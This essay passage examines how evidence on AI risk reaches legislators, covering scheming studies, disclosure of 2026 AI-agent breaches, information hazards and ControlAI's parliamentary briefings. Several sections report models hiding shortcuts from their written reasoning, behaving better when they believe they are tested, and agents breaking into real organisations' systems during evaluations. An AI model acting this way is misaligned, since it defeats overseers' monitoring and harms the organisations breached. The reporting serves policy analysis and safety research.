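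Open methods let sceptics and believers argue about the same thing, and replication can settle some of their arguments. But replicating work on frontier models usually requires the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organisation's published assessments and labels each by the developer's role. METR assessed the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models without the developers' involvement, and because these models are open-weight, anyone with enough computing power could repeat the work. METR labels most of its reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "Partnership".

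Few lawmakers will read a replication, so an official synthesis is easier for them to rely on. The most ambitious one on AI risk is the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Independent experts write the report and have the final say over its text, while an advisory panel nominated by countries and international organisations comments on drafts. The report summarises evidence and disagreements but does not recommend particular policies.

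A minister who cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report doesn't have to defend any one lab's experiment. She also knows that her counterparts in some thirty countries have the same document, and that each country had its own adviser on it. The report can also make disagreement among experts public. Two governments that read the chapter on loss of control will each learn that experts are divided and know that the other has learned it too, which at least stops either from claiming that science has settled the question.

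The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, doesn't need government approval, so its writers can be franker, but it is also easier to ignore. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the summaries later. The United States backed the first full edition of Bengio's report in 2025 but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed to TIME. The main attempt at an official common reference therefore lacks the support of the country where most frontier labs are based.

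Because the report is slow to produce, its writers issued two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025, but the current edition still stops before the incidents of summer 2026. A more basic limit is that the writers mostly have to work from what others have published, so a hundred experts can read everything available and still miss an alarming result that a lab keeps to itself.

### Are studies of scheming good enough to rely on?

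Publication also lets people challenge a finding. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at AISI, compared research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. Researchers who worked closely with the apes reported remarkable moments, such as when the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied films of his chimpanzee, Nim, he found that much of Nim's signing imitated what his teachers had just signed.

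Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in studies of scheming. They complain that researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes and often omit a comparison showing what a model does when the supposed motive for scheming is absent. They also find the theory weak, because researchers rarely define scheming precisely enough for an experiment to count against it. They object to describing models as if they had wants and beliefs, since readers will then assume more than the data support.

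Apollo's 2024 paper can fairly be defended on the grounds that a demonstration can matter without showing how often the behaviour occurs, and Apollo did not claim that its scenarios were realistic. But this defence supports only the claim that a model *can* scheme, and campaigners often need the stronger claim that models are likely to scheme in real use.

Researchers have also replied with better experiments. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which used more than 180 test environments. Training the model o3 against covert behaviour cut its rate from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers then altered what the models' written reasoning said about being tested. Models behaved better when they thought they were in a test and worse when they didn't, so part of the improvement might disappear outside the laboratory. These experiments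 answer the complaint about comparisons quite well but do less to answer the one about theory, and people who want to make scheming common knowledge still have no agreed definition of it.

### A penalty that reached the wrong place

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) disclosed that Google had accidentally made this reasoning less reliable in one of its training runs. Google was penalising a model for getting credit for tasks without doing them properly. It meant the penalty to apply only to the model's actions, but the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

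Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's full report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

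That comparison run makes the finding much more useful, because without it a reader could suppose that models talk less about shortcuts as training goes on. Other people can also use the result to interpret accidents elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means "chain of thought", a model's written reasoning) warns that such mistakes may leave developers with a misleading picture of their models, and that later models could partly inherit the habit. Google's numbers give some idea of how large the effect can be, though they come from one small run.

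Google had good reason to be open about this case, since the run was not part of any product and the result supported its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. It is harder to know what a lab would do if it found the same fault in its best-selling model. The details are also more than 90 pages into Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng posted them on a specialist forum four days after publication, so people who work on AI safety could soon assume that their colleagues had seen them, but few legislators could assume this of their own colleagues.

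### Who disclosed the breaches of summer 2026, and to whom

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said publicly that the agent had been running on OpenAI models that the company was testing. OpenAI also warned a software maker about a previously unknown flaw the models had found in its product, and briefed the Safety and Security Committee that oversees OpenAI's work. A week later it added that the models had got into four accounts on other services, and said it would notify the owners of those services directly.

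OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations. On 27 July Anthropic notified the organisations and the company that had built the tests, and on 30 July it informed the public. To protect the victims, it withheld their names and most of the transcripts.

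The two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and might never have found out without OpenAI's announcement. Meta then reported something similar about its own models, so one public admission had prompted at least one other lab, and possibly two, to make their own. This is some evidence that publicity between competitors is useful, although each lab could also act on the news alone. Anthropic, for example, could search its files without knowing what Meta would do.

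Both companies' first accounts were incomplete. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August showed that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call had let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. It had then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

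Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had said that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. Its researchers then restarted recorded runs partway through and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real did little to change the behaviour of its Mythos 5 model until the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude said. Summerfield and colleagues had warned against much the same mistake, though they were worried that it would make models look more sinister, not more innocent as it did here.

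Anthropic blamed the early error partly on its wish to disclose quickly. A lab that waits for a full analysis will make fewer mistakes, but in the meantime the victims will stay exposed and rival labs won't know what to look for. Publishing early and issuing a correction later is probably better, as long as the correction reaches the people who read the first version.

News of the incidents reached well beyond the companies' usual readers. Thailand's national cybersecurity team, ThaiCERT, relayed OpenAI's disclosure on 31 July in *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development added Anthropic's disclosure to its public incident monitor as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

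US officials sought more information than the companies had volunteered. In August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked the company to preserve its internal documents. Hawley, who called OpenAI's test reckless, sent 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October. On 19 November, 26 members of the House of Representatives launched an AI safety caucus. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that its founders cited both companies' disclosures as a reason Congress needed to understand the risks better. Seven of the 26 were Republicans, despite the White House's opposition to regulating AI.

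Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the European Commission was looking into the incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission's AI Office found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU.

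*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Its powers are uncertain because the EU's AI Act exempts research, and both companies were testing models when the breaches happened. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers who doubt this are right, the EU would have weaker means of forcing disclosure about tests than about products, even though labs run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards during tests.

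### Who decides what comes out

Labs have given outsiders early access to their models for years, and OpenAI says it has supported such testing since GPT-4. In autumn 2026, two labs went further and let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic set out its terms in October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

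In November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay can matter more than a redaction, because even an unredacted warning about a model is of little use to a lawmaker if it arrives after the company has released a successor.

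Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's independence, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, while a lab can let an agreement lapse. METR's separate investigation of the summer's incidents has an initial term of eight weeks, and any extension requires both sides' agreement. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. METR wouldn't lose a fee if it published something unwelcome, but it could lose its access.

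Evaluators can reduce the harm from redactions by saying how much the redacted information matters to their conclusions. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the AI agents they use internally, on condition that the companies could approve which non-public facts appeared in the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where explicitly noted, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Readers who trust METR then know that any other redactions don't change its conclusions, and the companies don't have to reveal their secrets.

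The law requires some disclosure, mostly to governments. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. The public can't obtain the reports to the office through records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary, from which legislators may learn how many incidents there were but not which developers had them.

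Most of California's categories of reportable incident require that somebody has been hurt or that a catastrophe has begun. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but it excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour. It is therefore debatable whether the breach of Hugging Face had to be reported. Enforcement is also hard to observe. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it, and officials would not tell Fortune (2026) whether they were investigating.

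The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice sets a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. These reports are also confidential. Such laws ensure that some official knows about an incident, which is enough if that official can deal with it alone, but they do little to create common knowledge among legislators.

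Companies weigh their commercial interests when deciding what to disclose beyond what the law requires. When OpenAI declined to describe how it had built GPT-4 in 2023, it cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Outsiders can't easily separate the two motives, since both are reasons to say less. The commercial motive is clearer in other cases. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and had stopped one showing that Gemini compared poorly with its rivals. An employee also said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws. The Transformer article on insularity reported that former OpenAI employees described a similar filter there.

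### The case against openness

Some findings are dangerous to publish. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, and so can a general idea, if people learn from it that something is possible. Bostrom added that drawing attention to a fact can be dangerous even when the fact is already public, because an attacker would otherwise have to find the useful facts among a vast number of useless ones.

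Warning about a weapon can draw attackers' attention to it. In a 1999 memo that the journalist Alan Cullison found on a computer in Kabul, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group became aware of biological and chemical weapons only when its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy such weapons were to make. A campaign to make AI-assisted biological weapons common knowledge could in principle alert attackers in the same way, because it cannot inform every lawmaker without informing everyone else.

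Openness may also speed up a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that compete to build the first advanced AI and must decide how much to slow down for safety. A team can be careful if it knows it is far ahead, but it has to skimp on safety to stay in front if it knows a rival is just behind. In the model, the danger increases as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

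This result suggests that sharing information may not make labs more cautious. However, the model concerns knowledge of capabilities, and knowledge of the risk might make teams less eager to win. One finding often conveys both. A report that an AI model can discover flaws that experts had missed for decades will worry a minister, but competitors will also learn from it what they could build.

Most of these objections are to publishing details, which a publisher can often leave out. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that drug-discovery software had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours after they changed it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. They published this result but withheld the molecules, so policymakers learned of the danger without attackers gaining much they could use. But withholding details doesn't stop a paper from drawing attackers' attention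 to the idea, and it makes the claim harder for other researchers to check.

A staged release postpones the danger. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in progressively larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse. Many researchers thought the caution was a publicity stunt, and in hindsight the model was harmless. Computer security has a better-established version, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and publishes after a fix. This works because the people who need to know first are few and easy to identify.

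In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic published a long system card but did not put the model on general sale. Instead, it gave access through Project Glasswing to around fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

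Over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired at the time, so Anthropic described only a few. For some of the others it published a hash, a short code computed from a document without revealing its contents. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can release the document, and anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the company had the document when it published the hash. A hash can thus make it common knowledge that a lab had a particular finding on a particular date, years before the finding is safe to disclose.

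Until the documents are published, though, a hash can't show that the flaws are as serious as Anthropic says. The ministerial staff who asked CeSIA's head whether Mythos was hype could not try the model themselves. AISI could, and within a week it published its own results. Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. For most officials, these results were probably better evidence than a public release would have been, since few of them could have tested the model competently.

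Bloomberg reported within weeks that a small group of unauthorised users had got around the restriction and reached Mythos through a contractor's systems. The restriction also gave defenders little extra time. By July OpenAI's models were capable enough to break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had not needed Anthropic's methods to build them.

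## Briefing lawmakers in private and in public

A briefing is a meeting in which researchers or advocates explain findings to lawmakers, officials or their staff. Few lawmakers will read a system card, but many will spend an hour with someone who has. What they learn about AI depends mostly on the speaker, while what they learn about each other depends on who else attends and what anyone publishes afterwards.

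### Who hears whom

In a one-to-one meeting, a lawmaker learns nothing about her colleagues' views except what the adviser tells her. After a hundred such meetings, a hundred lawmakers may be worried about catastrophic AI risk, with only the adviser knowing how many are.

In a closed group session, everyone can see who else is there and hear what they ask. Anything a senator says aloud becomes common knowledge, or nearly so, among those present. Colleagues who weren't there may know that the session took place but can only guess what happened.

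A public hearing puts the same exchange on the record. A senator who tells a witness that she is frightened can't easily deny it later. Anyone can look up the recording, but most of her colleagues won't, because few people watch a two-hour hearing of a committee they don't sit on.

A published list of supporters usually results from briefings and contains almost no information about AI. But it shows who has taken a position, and each signatory knows the others can see her name. It comes closest to what the sixty silent lawmakers needed. In that example, though, the organiser released all the names at once. When a list grows one name at a time, the first signatories are publicly alone until others join.

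### ControlAI in Westminster

ControlAI's UK campaign combines one-to-one meetings with a public list. *Superintelligent AI*, the campaign's main web page, invites visitors to see it. The group knew no parliamentarians when it began contacting them in December 2024. García Martínez first looked for people with an interest in AI, but found this slow and turned to cold emails. She followed up relentlessly, and some recipients thanked her for it.

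She held about 70 briefings for parliamentarians and eight meetings with staff alone. Few of the parliamentarians knew much about AI, so she left the technology for later. She had learned that if she simply said AI could cause human extinction, the listener would ask how, and she would have to prove it as an adviser nobody had heard of. So she first quoted the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and handed over the list of signatories. Some parliamentarians remarked that even Bill Gates was on it. They then wanted to know why these people were worried, and she could explain how developers train AI systems.

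The rest of García Martínez's pitch was about why a politician should care. She used press cuttings and a YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI, which found that 79% of the UK public wanted an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. She also argued that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety first, as other dangerous industries do. Engineers have to show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, and drug companies have to run trials.

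She sets out the comparison as a formal argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. The weaker premise is probably that AI is similar enough to the other industries. Engineers know how to calculate the load on a bridge, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a highly capable AI system is safe. A rule that demanded such proof could amount to a ban. That might suit ControlAI, but a lawmaker could agree to the comparison without noticing that it might lead to a ban.

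García Martínez included little detail in her pitch because politicians who back a campaign have to defend it in their own words. Keeping it simple also makes sense if the aim is common knowledge, since colleagues can only pass on an argument they remember. Some parliamentarians suspected that company heads were exaggerating the danger to attract investment, and she answered that independent scientists and former employees had given the same warnings. One was confident that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Others were defeatist and asked how a state that couldn't get videos of suicides off the internet would manage something as powerful as AI.

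People had told ControlAI that no lawmaker would sign anything as strongly worded as its campaign statement, but one in three of the lawmakers she met signed it. The statement is a little more careful than that suggests. Its opening sentence only reports the 2023 warning, so it is accurate whether or not the warning is right. It then says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the UK to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. A lawmaker who signs therefore endorses a security claim and a policy, but need not think extinction is likely.

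### Later totals, and why the rate is 48.5%

ControlAI grew quickly after that. According to the impact report that Andrea posted, it briefed more than 200 parliamentarians between December 2024 and January 2026 and had more than 110 UK supporters. By March it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk in January 2026. The report credits ControlAI with prompting a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where witnesses included ControlAI staff and people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, another group that campaigns on AI risk.

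According to Andrea's report, about half of the UK lawmakers who are briefed go on to support the campaign. An analysis published in May 2026 by lgonza and a co-author gives a more precise figure of 48.5%. It counts only politicians who did not already support the campaign when their meeting began, and it excludes anyone who signed by email.

These exclusions matter because by 5 May the campaign had 125 signatories and had held a little over 160 UK meetings, and dividing signatories by meetings would give a misleading 78%. If there were 160 meetings, each with a different politician who had not yet signed, a rate of 48.5% means that about 78 people signed after a meeting and the other 47 or so signed some other way. The analysis attributes only five to ten signatures to the emails that ControlAI's subscribers sent to their representatives.

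The signing rate has also risen. A third of García Martínez's first 70 would be about 23 people, which leaves 55 signatures from the next 90 meetings, or roughly 60%. Some of those 55 may have met her early and signed late. The pitch may have improved, and AI was certainly in the news more. But Granovetter's threshold model would also predict the rise, because a politician who saw 100 colleagues on the list in 2026 had much less to fear from signing than one who saw ten.

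ControlAI reports that it has briefed more than 100 members of the US Congress and staff since mid-2025. Most were staff, since lgonza's analysis counts 18 members, along with staff at more than 90 offices, in roughly the first nine months. ControlAI has also helped people send over 195,000 messages to their elected officials. It asks Congress for a global prohibition on developing superintelligence, which is more than it first asked of Westminster. It does not support a moratorium on data centres because that would not remove the risk of extinction.

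The Canadian programme is largely the work of Ishual, who reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026) that he has briefed over 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025 and that more than 40 parliamentarians publicly support a statement released in June 2026. He describes one of his earlier efforts as an attempt to start a "preference cascade", in which people reveal views they had kept quiet once they see others doing so.

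### What the signatures prove

Anyone can count the names on a public list, but only ControlAI knows how many meetings it held and who refused. lgonza's analysis relies on ControlAI's own report, its website and private messages from its staff. lgonza and the co-authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer network that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose all this, but it makes the analysis less independent than it may look.

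Attendance was also voluntary. A politician who accepts a cold invitation to hear about AI risk is probably more open to the idea than one who ignores it, and might have been persuaded by news coverage alone. There was no comparison group of similar politicians who weren't briefed, so we can't tell from the signatures how many people the briefings persuaded. lgonza concedes this but argues that ControlAI must have been the main cause because parliamentarians elsewhere had not spoken out in such numbers.

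One analysis compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI signed up about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three advisers. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on European Union membership, signed up 87 members of Parliament in about a year but had well-connected founders and a sympathetic press. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took five and a half years to reach 246 supporters. These are useful benchmarks for speed, though the campaigns asked for different things.

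ControlAI has won support from a much smaller share of the Commons than The Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign for a climate law. The Big Ask got 412 MPs, 64% of the Commons, to sign a parliamentary motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. About 46 of ControlAI's 125 supporters are MPs, around 7% of the Commons.

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. By September Sobel had a bill to ban superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes several such efforts in Britain and the United States, including Sobel's. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied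 that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

One would expect that if the government's agreement were lacking, rather than backbenchers' awareness. ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers. By lgonza's count, UK ministers held at least 530 meetings on AI with industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

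### Brazilian mayors and reminder letters

Better evidence on whether informing officials changes policy comes from outside AI. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a national convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a session on a simple policy, sending taxpayers letters to remind them to pay. An experienced local presenter explained the letters and what randomised trials had found about them. The session lasted 45 minutes, as ControlAI's briefings do.

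Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended the session. Because they were younger and better educated than the other mayors, Hjort and colleagues compared all the mayors they had randomly invited with all those they had not, then adjusted for the low attendance. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities in the uninvited group were sending reminder letters. Attending the session raised the probability of sending them by 10 percentage points, so the average gain across all the invited mayors, including those who did not attend, was a little under 4 points.

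A second experiment helps explain the result. Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials to estimate how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, and then showed some of them the finding of a real study. On average, these officials moved their estimates towards the study's finding, and they moved them further when the study was large. About a quarter didn't change their estimates.

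So a single session can change what a government does more than a year later, without creating common knowledge among governments. But a mayor can send reminder letters on her own authority, at little cost, and doesn't need other mayors to do the same. The research on the letters was also well established and came through an association that the mayors trusted. People who brief lawmakers on AI ask for expensive laws that need a majority, on evidence that experts dispute. I expect a 45-minute session on extinction to have a smaller effect on policy, even if it changes as many minds.

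ControlAI could run a similar test. It tries to contact every lawmaker anyway, so it could choose at random whom to approach first, then compare how often the early and late groups raise superintelligence in Parliament. Briefed MPs may talk to colleagues who are still waiting, which would make the measured effect too small, although such conversations are also the aim of a campaign for common knowledge.

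### Four sessions in Congress

In September 2023, US Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a series of forums on AI, with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates among the guests. Fortune (2023) reported that the session was open to all 100 senators but closed to the public. Senators Josh Hawley and Elizabeth Warren both criticised the event, and Hawley objected to taking advice from what he called "the biggest monopolists in the world" (Fortune, 2023).

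Later that year, Republican senator Todd Young said the forums had surprised him because he "expected more disagreement" about the role of government, according to Fortune (2023). This is one of the few direct reports of a lawmaker revising his view of what his colleagues think. But it concerned general principles, which are easier to agree on than the text of a bill.

On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with company executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reposted by Rep. Dave Min's office, quotes members of both parties by name. Eric Burlison, a Republican, compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek. Eli Crane, also a Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who runs a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think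 AI would kill us but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

Everyone present could now tell that colleagues in both parties were anxious about AI. But they were anxious about different things, including fake pornography, energy use and the war with Iran, so the discussion gave them little reason to expect support for any particular law. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Maxwell Frost, said he did not "have faith in this institution" to set up sensible guardrails. A remark like that can make everyone think it less likely that enough others will act, even though Frost himself wanted action.

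Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, tried both open and closed formats. In April he held a livestreamed panel with American and Chinese scientists and complained of "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. Anyone could watch the panel, but senators could not learn from it what other senators thought.

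In September, Senator Sanders invited his colleagues to a private briefing. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reports that his letter cited Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and proposed an hour on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the breach of Hugging Face. Because it was a "Dear Colleague" letter, which members of Congress circulate to each other, senators who stayed away could still know that others had received the same invitation.

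Stan (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that no AI company was on the list of speakers. This avoided Hawley's complaint about the 2023 forum, but it also meant that nobody from OpenAI was due to answer questions about what its agents had done. Two of the three speakers were well known for their alarm about AI.

Senators at the briefing could see which Republicans and Democrats had come and what worried them, while the public mostly heard about it from a speaker. Three days later, Tegmark, who had helped give the briefing, told Fox that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously and that he wanted an "FDA for AI", modelled on the US drug regulator (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He may be right about lawmakers, but he had a reason to call the briefing a success.

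A week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The briefing didn't prompt the bill, since LaCasse had already reported the plan for one before the briefing took place. On 29 September, two weeks after the briefing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Two weeks is a short time in the Senate, but the hour with Hinton had evidently not resolved whatever was holding up the negotiations.

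The next day Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, testified in public to a Senate subcommittee. Hawley chaired it, and Andy Kim was its senior Democrat. In his five-minute talk, reproduced in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he gave about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate all of AI research by the end of 2028. He warned that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests may soon be almost no evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

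He recommended much more transparency, because METR had been allowed to examine only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had been on the premises for just six days. He also recommended moving computing power away from the race to automate AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share. He said a real slowdown by companies would be visible in the trend towards automation.

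Hawley and Kim heard these claims together, so each can assume that the other remembers them. But a senator on another committee can't assume that her colleagues know what Kokotajlo said unless the press or another senator brings it up. OpenAI can dispute the claim about the six days, and researchers can check the 50% forecast in 2029.

### Candour and the record

Private meetings let people admit what they don't know. García Martínez found that parliamentarians welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions", though one became slightly uneasy when she took notes too eagerly. She could also correct mistaken beliefs, such as faith in company boards, that a politician might never have voiced on camera.

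But a politician risks nothing by agreeing in private. García Martínez notes that parliamentarians are usually too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so she ignores compliments and looks for a signature, an introduction to a colleague or an offer to host an event. Private talks also let a lawmaker sound worried to a campaigner and unconcerned to a company.

A statement on the record is harder to take back than a private one, and even an evasive one can be informative. On 11 September 2026 Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, asked the UK government what discussions it was holding with other governments about international regulation of superintelligent AI. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described the work of AISI and an international network on AI measurement that Britain chairs. It did not mention superintelligence or any talks about regulating it.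 Every member of Parliament can now cite that omission, which they could not do if a minister had given the same answer in private.

Publicity also has a drawback, because a lawmaker who has opposed regulation in public may defend that position long after she begins to doubt it. It therefore makes sense to let lawmakers ask questions in private before inviting them to commit in public. ControlAI follows roughly this order, moving from a briefing to a signature and then to a speech or an amendment. A group that stops after the briefing may teach a lawmaker a good deal without helping her colleagues learn where she stands.

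### Instruction and lobbying

ControlAI uses the same 45-minute briefing to explain AI risk to lawmakers and to lobby them to take a particular position. It is open about what it wants, but a lawmaker who hears only its pitch will learn who signed the 2023 statement and may not learn how much AI researchers disagree about the danger.

Parliament also has its own researchers who brief MPs. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), an introduction published by the House of Commons Library in October 2026, says that experts disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The Library doesn't ask MPs to sign anything, and its paper is probably a better guide to the state of the evidence than a campaigner's pitch. But a busy MP may never open it, while ControlAI's staff will keep emailing her until she agrees to meet.

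*Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021), a commentary on the Brazilian experiment, warns that motivated groups may overload local officials with selective evidence. Mayors who respond to good research from a trusted source may also respond to bad research from one, so the experiment does not show that such persuasion is always harmless.

Companies also lobby, on a much larger scale. lgonza counted 8.7 industry voices for every non-industry voice in AI meetings at the UK's science and technology department. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 such meetings, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups together. Several parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

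## How news coverage selects and changes a finding

Before a press article reaches a lawmaker, a reporter has picked one result from a long document, an editor has cut the story to length, and someone has written a headline. The choice of result determines which findings the public hears about, and the editing and headline can change what people take a finding to mean.

Each reader of a news story knows that many other people have seen it, so the story can help create common knowledge of a distorted finding as easily as of an accurate one.

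### Which AI risks make the news

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, measured which risks reporters write about. They searched a global news database for 40 AI-related terms and collected English-language articles from the United States, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 178,172 articles on recognised news sites but could download only 31,252, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages.

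They then used a language model, GPT-4o, to find the articles that described harm from AI, summarise each harm and sort it into one of seven categories from MIT's catalogue of AI risks. This left 12,385 articles. The researchers also sorted 300 of the harms by hand, and the model scored 0.90 against their labels, where 1 would be perfect. For the American articles, they used a media-rating site to group outlets by political leaning. The table gives the share of articles that mention each of four kinds of harm, and one article can mention several.

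| Kind of harm | Lowest and highest country | US left-wing outlets | US right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Israel 25.1%, South Africa 44.6% | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | US 31.1%, Australia 38.6% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | India 15.5%, Israel 25.9% | 24.9% | 36.1% |
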